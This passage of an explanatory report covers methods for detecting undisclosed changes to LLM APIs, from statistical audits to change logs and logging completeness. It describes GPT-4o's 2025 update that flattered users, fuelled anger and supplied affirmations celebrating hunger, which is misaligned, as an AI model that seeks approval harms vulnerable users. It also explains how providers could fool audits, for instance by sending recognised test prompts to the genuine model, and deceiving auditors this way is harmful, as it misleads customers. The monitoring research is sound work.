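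The audit doesn't establish that 11 endpoints ran the wrong model, because quantised weights or wrongly implemented sampling settings could have produced the same result. The audit also provides little evidence about quality. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two sources of answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

### When the provider tries to pass the test

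Cai and colleagues considered providers that substitute models and try to hide it. Asking a model its name is unreliable because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give another. Benchmark scores do little to reveal quantisation. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at distinguishing quantised models from the originals, although earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy at distinguishing unrelated models.

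Random mixing is harder to detect. When only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of the model, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it flagged dishonest providers no more often than honest ones.

Cai and colleagues found that, even without mixing, the test's power against 8-bit versions of smaller models stayed below 20%, whereas Gao and colleagues reported a median of 77.4%. The two teams calculated their thresholds differently, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Cai and colleagues used permutations, which can reduce power somewhat, but Gao and colleagues saw the same trends with either method. A customer who plans to rely on such a test should first try it on a known change to a similar model.

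Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to hide a change. They regard hardware attestation as the most robust alternative, though it requires the provider's cooperation. But many changes aren't attempts to cheat, and the main obstacle to detecting such changes has been the cost of frequent testing.

### Tracking probabilities instead of words

Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability of each likely token along with the text. These log probabilities carry much more information than the token itself. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, the model will still usually output it, and someone who sees only the text would need many samples to notice the change.

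In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x" several times, requesting a single token of output each time. They average each candidate token's log probability and compare the averages with those from an earlier period. If one token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.26 and another's from −2.50 to −2.46, the average absolute change is 0.05. A permutation test then shows whether that change is unusually large, given the fluctuations that server load causes.

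Researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights, and used these to compare log probability tracking with two other methods. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the MMD test scored 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the MMD test.

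Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, starting in mid-2025. Because so many tests would produce many false alarms at an ordinary threshold, they flagged a change only if the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. 34 of the changes were on models with published weights, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same.

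Most of these changes are unconfirmed. The researchers contacted four providers about suspected changes they had seen by July. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens had changed but their probabilities hadn't, which probably means the provider altered the program that turns tokens into text.

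The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter. A dishonest provider could also recognise a prompt of "x" sent every hour and answer it from the original model.

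### Prompts with two equally likely answers

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response, because a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

The number of samples needed to detect a small model update depends on temperature. A model gives every token a score, and if the scores of the top two differ by *g*, the first has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)) against the second at temperature *T*. Suppose the two are tied, so that each has a probability of 50%, and an update raises *g* from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises to only 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt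 that used to produce both tokens now almost always produces one, and a handful of samples is enough. If the scores had differed by 1 before the update, the model would produce the first token practically every time at this low temperature both before and after, and the test would not detect the change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change goes to infinity if the top tokens are tied, and to zero if one token leads. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they occur in practice, partly because computers round numbers and partly because of the same server variation that makes single answers unreliable.

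A program finds these prompts by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, and later checks take three samples from each of five prompts. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine small models, at a projected cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that used only text, a variant of the MMD test, reached 0.88 for $67.

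The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, which replaced Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different, larger model on January 29. Two others may relate to another entry in the same changelog. The analysis counted a change only if it followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four more, so it would have excluded anything as short as the 16-hour Grok update of July 2025.

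### Allowing for differences between honest providers

A customer who compares an API with a trusted copy of the model also has to account for differences in how honest providers run it. Providers choose different temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens at different cutoffs, and may add a default system prompt or penalties that discourage repeated words, often without documenting any of this. A test calibrated on one reference configuration may flag all of these providers. If the tester raises the threshold until they all pass, the test may miss a real substitution.

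*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which a provider answers only some requests with a cheaper model. Its method distinguishes this substitution from a higher temperature by measuring how probable the answers are under the advertised model. A higher temperature makes answers somewhat less probable across the whole batch, while a substitute model produces a few very improbable answers and leaves the rest unchanged.

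The tester sends 200 different prompts, collects one answer to each, and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate the probability of every token in the answers. This requires the model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude, but it doesn't require log probabilities from the provider.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. For each answer, the program adds up the surprisals, subtracts the total that the model would expect from its own writing, and divides by the standard deviation:

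*z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If an answer's expected total under the model is 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and the actual total is 34, then *z* is 3.5. The program calculates *z* for every answer at each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and picks the temperature at which the *z* values for the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings would cause. The program then counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3.

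To decide how many such answers to allow, the tester generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates honest audits of each. The tester finds the 95th percentile of the count for each configuration and uses the highest as the threshold, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below about 5% for every configuration in the pool. For short answers from one of the models, the threshold was 7, so an endpoint failed if 8 or more of its 200 answers scored above 3. If a provider uses another model for 10% of answers, about 20 of the 200 come from that model, and roughly 8 of those have to score above 3 for the endpoint to fail.

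Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 ordinary endpoints they classed as honest and some from six substitute models. Some requests fixed the temperature and limited responses to 30 tokens, while others used the provider's default settings and allowed up to 400. In simulated audits of the 26 endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%, and for most endpoints it was well below 1%.

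The table gives the power of a 200-request audit when 10% of the answers come from a substitute.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
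| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The audit's power is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. Doubling the number of requests raises power from 0.33 to 0.62 in one of them and from 0.42 to 0.71 in another, but barely improves it in the third. Even when the developer's version of the old model supplies a quarter of the long answers, the audit catches it at most 7% of the time. The same model from an outside provider is much easier to detect, so how a provider runs a substitute can matter as much as which model it is. A pass is weak evidence that a provider hasn't quietly gone back to the previous release.

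Older tests did worse in this comparison. Once Mei and colleagues calibrated the MMD test on the same pool of honest configurations, it had no power to detect 10% substitution on short answers. The rank-based uniformity test, which checks how the API's answers rank against about 100 answers per prompt from a local copy (described in *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), also had no power. Mei and colleagues adapted these competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

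The evaluation has other limits. Mei and colleagues simulated the dishonest traffic by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers from their local copy, and did not catch a real provider substituting models. They judged endpoints honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short test of whether each one applied the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting models, they would have counted its low alarm rate as a success.

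The results also depend on which configurations the tester considers legitimate. When the team removed word penalties from the pool of legitimate configurations, the false-alarm rate on short answers for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. The pool also includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the test accepts quantisation by design, and endpoints with 4-bit weights almost always passed on short answers. That is reasonable for someone checking whether a provider is selling the wrong model, but a shop that approved a model at 16 bits would also want to know about a switch to 4 bits. Comparing an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones is a better test for that.

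### What a positive result establishes

A positive result is evidence that the outputs differ from the reference by more than the test's threshold allows. That evidence is stronger when real changes are more common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints substitute 10% of their answers, and that an audit has a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, the worst that Mei and colleagues measured. The audit would flag about 35 of the 50 and about 66 of the 950 that substitute nothing, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged endpoints would be false alarms. A second audit with fresh prompts would greatly reduce that share, because about 24 of the 50 but only 5 of the 950 would fail both times.

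Even a repeatable result doesn't identify the cause. One endpoint in the API-TAIL study failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. Its provider discloses that it adds its own system prompt, which could explain the failures even if the provider hadn't substituted another model. New chips or a software update can also shift a model's outputs, and log probability tracking doesn't distinguish these changes from new weights.

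A positive result also doesn't show whether the model has become less safe. Chauvin and colleagues use a single letter as a prompt because most changes to a model affect its response to everything, including "x". The size of the shift on "x" doesn't indicate whether the model will now give legal advice or approve a refund it shouldn't. Some harmful changes may not affect the response to "x" at all. For example, a provider could loosen a filter that acts only on messages about weapons.

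The test also has to reach the system that changed. Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok incidents as a reason to monitor APIs, but xAI's faulty instructions were in the bot that replies on X. A developer who tested Grok through xAI's API might have seen no change.

After a repeated alarm, the shop should save the new answers, ask the provider what changed and rerun the safety tests that supported its approval. The provider may decline to explain, as Lambda and Nebius did, so the shop shouldn't wait for a reply before running the tests. It should also run them on a schedule, even without an alarm, because a change too small or too specific for these methods to detect can still matter to its customers.

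## Can behaviour and operating metrics reveal what change records miss?

Behaviour and operating metrics can reveal some changes that nobody logged, and some that people logged and approved without foreseeing the harm. They detect changes more slowly than a digest comparison and rarely identify the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of three incidents in which their tests missed a serious problem and users' reports helped to expose it.

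A customer who tests an API sees only the answers to its own prompts, while an operator also sees the live traffic, how long each request took, what it cost and which tools the model called.

### What each signal responds to

NVIDIA's *A Guide to Monitoring Machine Learning Models in Production* explains that an operator needs to track a model's answers as well as operating figures such as cost and latency (response time), because a badly configured model can give customers wrong answers in a valid format while the servers run without errors.

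The table lists signals that the shop from the earlier examples could track, with illustrative causes.

| Signal | A change that would move it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Score on fixed test prompts | A server loads the wrong weights | Chance; an answer key that is out of date |
| Refusal rate | Someone deletes a line from the system prompt | A news story leads customers to ask about a forbidden topic |
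| Filter-trigger rate | Someone loosens the threshold | One person sends a burst of abusive messages |
| Output length | A new instruction asks for brevity | More customers ask yes-or-no questions |
| Tool-call pattern | The model loses part of the conversation history | A product recall brings in more refund requests |
| Latency | The provider swaps in a smaller, faster model | A quiet night |
| Cost per request | The system stops reusing text it has already processed | Customers paste in longer messages |
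| Error rate | An edit breaks a tool | A supplier has a short outage |
| User complaints | Almost any change that people notice | A price rise |

A single signal can be ambiguous. NVIDIA gives the example of a fraud detector that suddenly flags many more card payments. The format of its input may have changed, another service may be malfunctioning, or fraud may have increased.

Fixed test prompts help rule out the last kind of explanation, because the questions stay the same. If the shop's daily test prompts still produce 10 refusals while refusals to customers double, the customers have probably started asking different things. If both rise, the system has probably changed. However, test prompts may not take the same path as real traffic. A program that sends 100 short questions from one account at 4 a.m. could miss a fault that affects only long conversations or busy servers.

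A fall in a metric matters as much as a rise. If the output filter normally blocks 50 replies a day and today blocks none, the filter has more likely stopped working than the system has stopped producing bad replies. The operator can check metrics that follow a daily or weekly pattern, such as latency, by comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks.

The share of live answers that are correct would be the most informative measure, but calculating it requires labels, meaning known correct answers. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. Output length and tool calls don't need labels, so a program can calculate them for every request. Complaints don't need labels either, but they come from an unrepresentative group. One attendee at the NIST workshops expected that most people would ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy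 would reply. A sudden rise in complaints can still be informative if they are collected the same way as before.

### A detector for small, lasting shifts

An alarm that looks at each day separately wastes information. With 100 test requests a day and an alarm at 16 refusals, the shop had only about a 22% chance per day of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 13%. But several slightly high days in a row are stronger evidence than any one of them. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up:

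S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

- *t* is the day.
- *x(t)* is the number of refusals on day *t*.
- *m* is the average number of refusals in the approved state, here 10.
- *k* is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating.
- *S(t)* is the running total after day *t*. It starts at zero, so S(0) = 0.

The alarm sounds when *S(t)* exceeds a threshold, *h*. According to SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a guide to a statistics program, *k* is typically half a standard deviation, which suits a shift of one standard deviation, and the program's default for *h* is five standard deviations. For 100 independent requests a day with a 10% refusal rate, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so *k* is 1.5 and *h* is 15. Each day, *S(t)* therefore changes by the number of refusals minus 11.5, which is the expected 10 plus *k*. It can't fall below zero, so a long run of days with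 few refusals can't hide a later increase.

In this invented run, the true refusal rate rises from 10% to 13% on day 4.

| Day | Refusals | Refusals − 11.5 | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 15 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 13 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 11 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 14 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
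| 11 | 12 | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| 12 | 13 | 1.5 | 15.5 |

The alarm sounds on day 12, although no single day reached 16 refusals. The total was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the change took effect around day 4, so the operator can start there in the change log.

With these settings, the detector takes about 10 days on average to pick up a rise to 13%, and gives a false alarm less than once a year. To get a similarly low false-alarm rate by checking each day separately, the shop would have to raise its threshold to 20 refusals, and detecting the same rise would take about a month on average. The original threshold of 16 would detect it in four or five days, but gives about 15 false alarms a year.

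According to *XCHART Statement*, a page in SAS's statistics manual, the cumulative sum has an advantage in detecting shifts of between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. It is less useful for large jumps. If refusals went from 10 to 25 overnight, the cumulative sum would reach only 13.5 on the first day, while a single-day threshold of 20 would trigger immediately. The shop can run both the cumulative sum and the single-day threshold.

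JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes a variation in which the total begins at a "head start" above zero. This would suit the days after a planned release, when a fault is more likely than usual. If the shop had released an update on day 4 and reset the total to 7.5, the same refusals would have set off the alarm on day 7. To detect a fall in refusals, such as when a filter has stopped blocking, the program keeps a second total that adds *m* − *k* − *x(t)* each day.

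If customers permanently change what they ask, a detector on live traffic will keep raising alarms until someone updates the baseline, *m*. But a program that recalculates *m* every week from recent data could miss a slow decline entirely, because *m* would shift along with it.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic, these reports were at first hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. By the end of the month they were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation and found three separate faults.

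The first was the misrouting described earlier, which affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on August 5 and 16% at its peak. It affected some users more than others because routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

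The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on August 25 or 26 (its account gives both dates). The code exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The new code had removed a workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem, and that workaround happened to hide the bug. An operation meant to find the most probable tokens then sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time,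 and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so together the symptoms looked like random variation. Specific examples from users helped engineers separate the faults. *Model output quality* (2025), a log on Anthropic's status page, records that the company had identified the root causes by September 12. That was 38 days after the first fault began.

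The Thai words show the value of a narrow signal. Suppose one English conversation in a million normally contains a stray Thai word, and a fault raises this to one in 10,000. Among 100,000 conversations, the expected number containing one would rise from 0.1 to 10, which is easy to notice, even though overall accuracy would hardly change. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. But an operator has to think of a symptom in advance to test for it, and few people would have predicted this one.

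### How many answers an evaluation would have to score

A general accuracy test can miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic did not publish accuracy figures, so suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time when requests go to the right servers and 80% of the time when they go to the wrong ones. Overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.4% if 16% of requests were misrouted, but only to 89.92% if 0.8% were.

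To compare accuracy before and after the change, the operator needs to score about this many requests in each period:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* is the accuracy before the change and *p₂* the accuracy after it. The constant *a* is 1.960 for a two-sided test at 5% significance (a 5% false-alarm rate), and *b* is 0.842 for 80% power. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* describes this pair of values as the usual target. The first factor, (1.960 + 0.842)², is about 7.85.

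- With 16% of requests affected: n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1025) / 0.016² ≈ 5,900.
- With 0.8% affected: n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0906) / 0.0008² ≈ 2.2 million.

The drop in accuracy is 20 times smaller in the second case. Because the formula squares the drop, the required sample is almost 400 times larger. An operator could perhaps score 5,900 answers in each period, but most could not score 2.2 million.

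NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives a formula for comparing one sample with a known baseline. Using a known baseline roughly halves the number of requests needed, to about 2,900 when 16% are affected, because only the new period contributes random error. An operator with a long history of scores can come close to this. Sticky routing increases the number needed, because messages from one conversation are likely to reach the same server, so twenty of them carry less information than twenty from different conversations.

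Splitting the results by server helps far more. If the operator compares requests on the misconfigured route with all others, the full drop from 90% to 80% is visible, and the formula gives n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 200 requests from each group. This number is the same whether the route carries 16% of traffic or 0.8%.

The operator usually won't know in advance which route is at fault. It could score a sample from each of ten routes, but ten comparisons give ten chances of a false alarm. Tightening the significance level for each comparison from 5% to 0.5% corrects for this and raises the sample to about 330 per route, or 3,300 in total, which is still far fewer than 2.2 million in each of two periods. The smaller sample is enough only if each trace records which server handled the request and one of the ten groups consists mainly of affected requests. If the fault affects a few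 requests on every server, splitting by server won't help, though splitting by request length or hardware might.

The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, so comparing platforms might have suggested that the fault was in Anthropic's own routing. Anthropic's remedy includes running quality evaluations continuously on production systems, where test requests can encounter routing faults like this one.

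### Matching alarms to the change log

Once a detector suggests when a problem began, the operator can look up what changed around that time. CNCF's *The debug trap* (2025), from a foundation that supports open-source software, sorts the changes behind failures into code, infrastructure, configuration and traffic. It describes engineers who spent 240 minutes on a problem that took five minutes to reverse, because nobody had asked at the start what had changed. A change log can show changes in the first three categories, but it has no entry for a surge in customers' requests, because nobody at the company made that change.

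A logged change sometimes precedes an alarm by chance. If a company makes 12 logged changes a day at random times, the two hours before an alarm contain one change on average, and at least one change 63% of the time. An engineer who always blames the most recent change will therefore usually find something to blame, even when the alarm came from a rise in traffic. Companies that release more often have more such coincidences.

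In *Debug production safely*, Copes suggests two further checks: reversing the suspected change to see whether the problem goes away, and asking whether the change explains both what broke and what kept working. If an update altered only the shop's image search but refunds also slowed down, either the two share some resource or the update isn't the cause. When a problem began somewhere in a series of 50 updates, Copes recommends a binary search: testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the fault, and repeating. This takes about six tests instead of 50.

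Anthropic's misrouting fault shows how the timing of a change and the effect of reversing it can both mislead engineers about a fault's cause. A routing error was introduced on August 5, and a routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the misrouting worse. Negative reports jumped that day, but Anthropic says it didn't immediately connect them to the change. Matching the reports to the log would have pointed to the load-balancing change, and reversing it would probably have reduced the misrouting to about 0.8%. The complaints might then have died down, and the engineers could have closed the case without fixing the original error. Engineers can get stronger evidence from a controlled test, in which they run two copies that differ only in the suspected change and send both the same requests.

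### OpenAI's approved update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with an updated version, and finished the rollout the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them.

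OpenAI had reviewed and approved this update, so comparing the running model with the approved one would have shown no discrepancy. The problem was the evidence used to approve it. Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. So did A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related issues, but none of its deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. It decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

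The A/B test was probably a weaker check than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Training had therefore pushed the model towards the same kind of approval that the A/B test measured, so a high score could mean that the model was more helpful or merely that it had learned to please. Attendees at the NIST workshops raised the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimise for it.

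After the rollout, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and the problem was clear fairly quickly, by Sunday, April 27. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't have to search for the change responsible, because the problem had followed a known release. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people.

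The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the use of fresher data, so a log entry for the release would not have shown which part caused the harm. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's release notes had also said too little about the changes, which left outsiders with less information.

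### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, none of which affected the API.

| In force | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
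| March 26 to April 10 | A bug discarded Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had once been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| April 16 to April 20 | A new prompt line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | Worse coding |

Anthropic made all three changes itself, through its normal process. It made the first deliberately, after tests showed slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. The second was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Its faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many staff used different builds from the public, according to InfoQ (2026), and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public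 version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

A cost metric might have provided an earlier clue. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing text it has already processed, but the bug kept altering that text, so the system had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of how often the system reused text would probably have shown a sharp difference from March 26 between sessions that had ever been idle for an hour and those that had not. If the chart had combined all sessions, those that had never been idle that long would have diluted the effect.

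Tool-call patterns also seem to have shifted. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found a shift from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away, along with shallower reasoning. Lower effort and missing reasoning would be expected to have roughly this effect, although Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report. Users who moved from exploring a project to finishing it could produce a similar pattern, so an operator would want to compare sessions on similar tasks. But the measurement can easily be repeated every day because it does not require known correct answers.

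The timing of the third change made its effects hard to isolate. Anthropic added the prompt line on the same day that it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so either could have caused complaints that began that day. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the new model couldn't be the whole explanation.

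A small test can easily miss a drop of this size. If it meant a fall from 90% to 87%, detecting it would take about 1,800 scored tasks with each version of the prompt, by the formula above. Giving both versions the same tasks would probably reduce that number, because differences in task difficulty would cancel out.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it will also add trial periods and gradual rollouts. If a gradual rollout assigns users to the old and new versions at random, both versions receive the same mix of requests in the same hour, so a difference between them is much less likely to be due to timing. OpenAI's earlier A/B test compared two versions of GPT-4o in a similar way but didn't measure sycophancy.

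## How is logging completeness measured?

An operator measures logging completeness by comparing a log with independent evidence of what happened, because the log has no entries for events it missed. If a shop's payment log shows 400 refunds for Tuesday, it may be complete or it may have missed 20. When an engineer searches the log for a change to the refund limit and finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the log was to record such a change.

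Logging completeness is the share of expected events that the system recorded with all required fields and that the operator can still retrieve. The operator therefore has to list the expected events and required fields first, because a figure such as "99% complete" has no definite meaning without that list.

### Where records go missing

Completeness has five components, and a log can do well on four of them and badly on the fifth.

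| Component | What it measures | An invented failure at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of systems, workloads or request paths connected to logging at all | A new payment server has no logging program |
| Event capture | Share of events on connected systems that reach the log | A full disk makes the program discard entries |
| Required fields | Share of captured events with every required field | Refund entries lack the amount |
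| Timeliness | Share of entries that engineers can search by a set deadline | Entries arrive six hours after the alarm program looked for them |
| Retention | Share of entries that still exist when someone needs them | The system deletes entries after 30 days, and a complaint arrives on day 40 |

**Coverage** applies to kinds of events as well as machines. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its main audit log would begin recording how administrators manage agents for Copilot, its AI assistant, through actions such as deploying an agent, updating it or changing its settings. Before this change, a customer could have turned on auditing for every employee and still had no record of these actions in that log.

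**Event capture** failed on a large scale at Microsoft in September 2024. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that the failure began at about 23:00 UTC on September 2, when a fix to the log collection service triggered a bug in the monitoring agents, the programs that upload logs from Microsoft's servers. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, the part of the agent that uploads logs gradually deadlocked, with its processes waiting for one another indefinitely. The agent kept collecting entries and saving them locally. Restarting it let it upload the saved entries, but if its storage had filled up before the restart, the agent had overwritten the oldest ones, and Microsoft could not recover them.

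Microsoft detected the fault on September 5 and two weeks later began restarting the agents periodically as a partial workaround. The affected records included sign-in logs and security alerts, which customers use to spot intruders. The security company Mitiga lists gaps in the alerts of one Microsoft product from September 5 to October 3. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back a service change and notified all affected customers. But according to Digitpatrox, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies with missing logs that had received no notice. Microsoft called the data "partially incomplete", a phrase that doesn't specify how much was missing.

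Some logs can start flowing again after a repair that hasn't fixed the fault, so an engineer who checks only in the first few minutes could close the incident too early. This could have happened in a smaller failure on July 25, 2024, when the database that stored logs for a hosting platform at the UK's Ministry of Justice (2024) ran out of disk space. The programs that forward logs had nowhere to send them, and their buffers filled up. Staff restarted these programs at 14:59 and some logs began to flow, but the same error returned within minutes. At 15:18 somebody noticed the full disk, and the logs recovered after staff enlarged it by half.

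**Required fields** can be missing even when every event has an entry. In August 2025, Zack Korman disclosed in an article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that Microsoft's audit log did not record which file Copilot had accessed in some cases. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) explains that the log contained an event for the exchange but not the file's name. Counting events would not have revealed the gap, and an investigator searching for everyone who had used a certain confidential file would have missed these accesses. Microsoft fixed the problem, and when Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix on one file, the details were present.

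**Timeliness** matters because late entries look like missing ones until they arrive. Datadog stores and analyses other firms' logs. After an outage in October 2025, its *Multiple products impacted with data delays* (2025) warned that searches covering the affected period might appear incomplete for some customers while the company loaded delayed data. Datadog finished loading the data on October 22. An alarm program that counted refusals before then could have found very few and classed the system as healthy. Operators should therefore report how long after the events they measured completeness. The relevant delay may be a minute for an alarm and a day for an investigation.

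**Retention** rules delete entries by age or by size. Age limits are easy to understand but often shorter than an investigation. In 2025, Anthropic took 38 days from the start of the first fault to identify the causes of Claude's decline. If it had kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, it would by then have lost the records of the fault's first week. Microsoft raised its default retention for audit logs from 90 to 180 days after hackers read the email of US organisations in 2023, according to Help Net Security.

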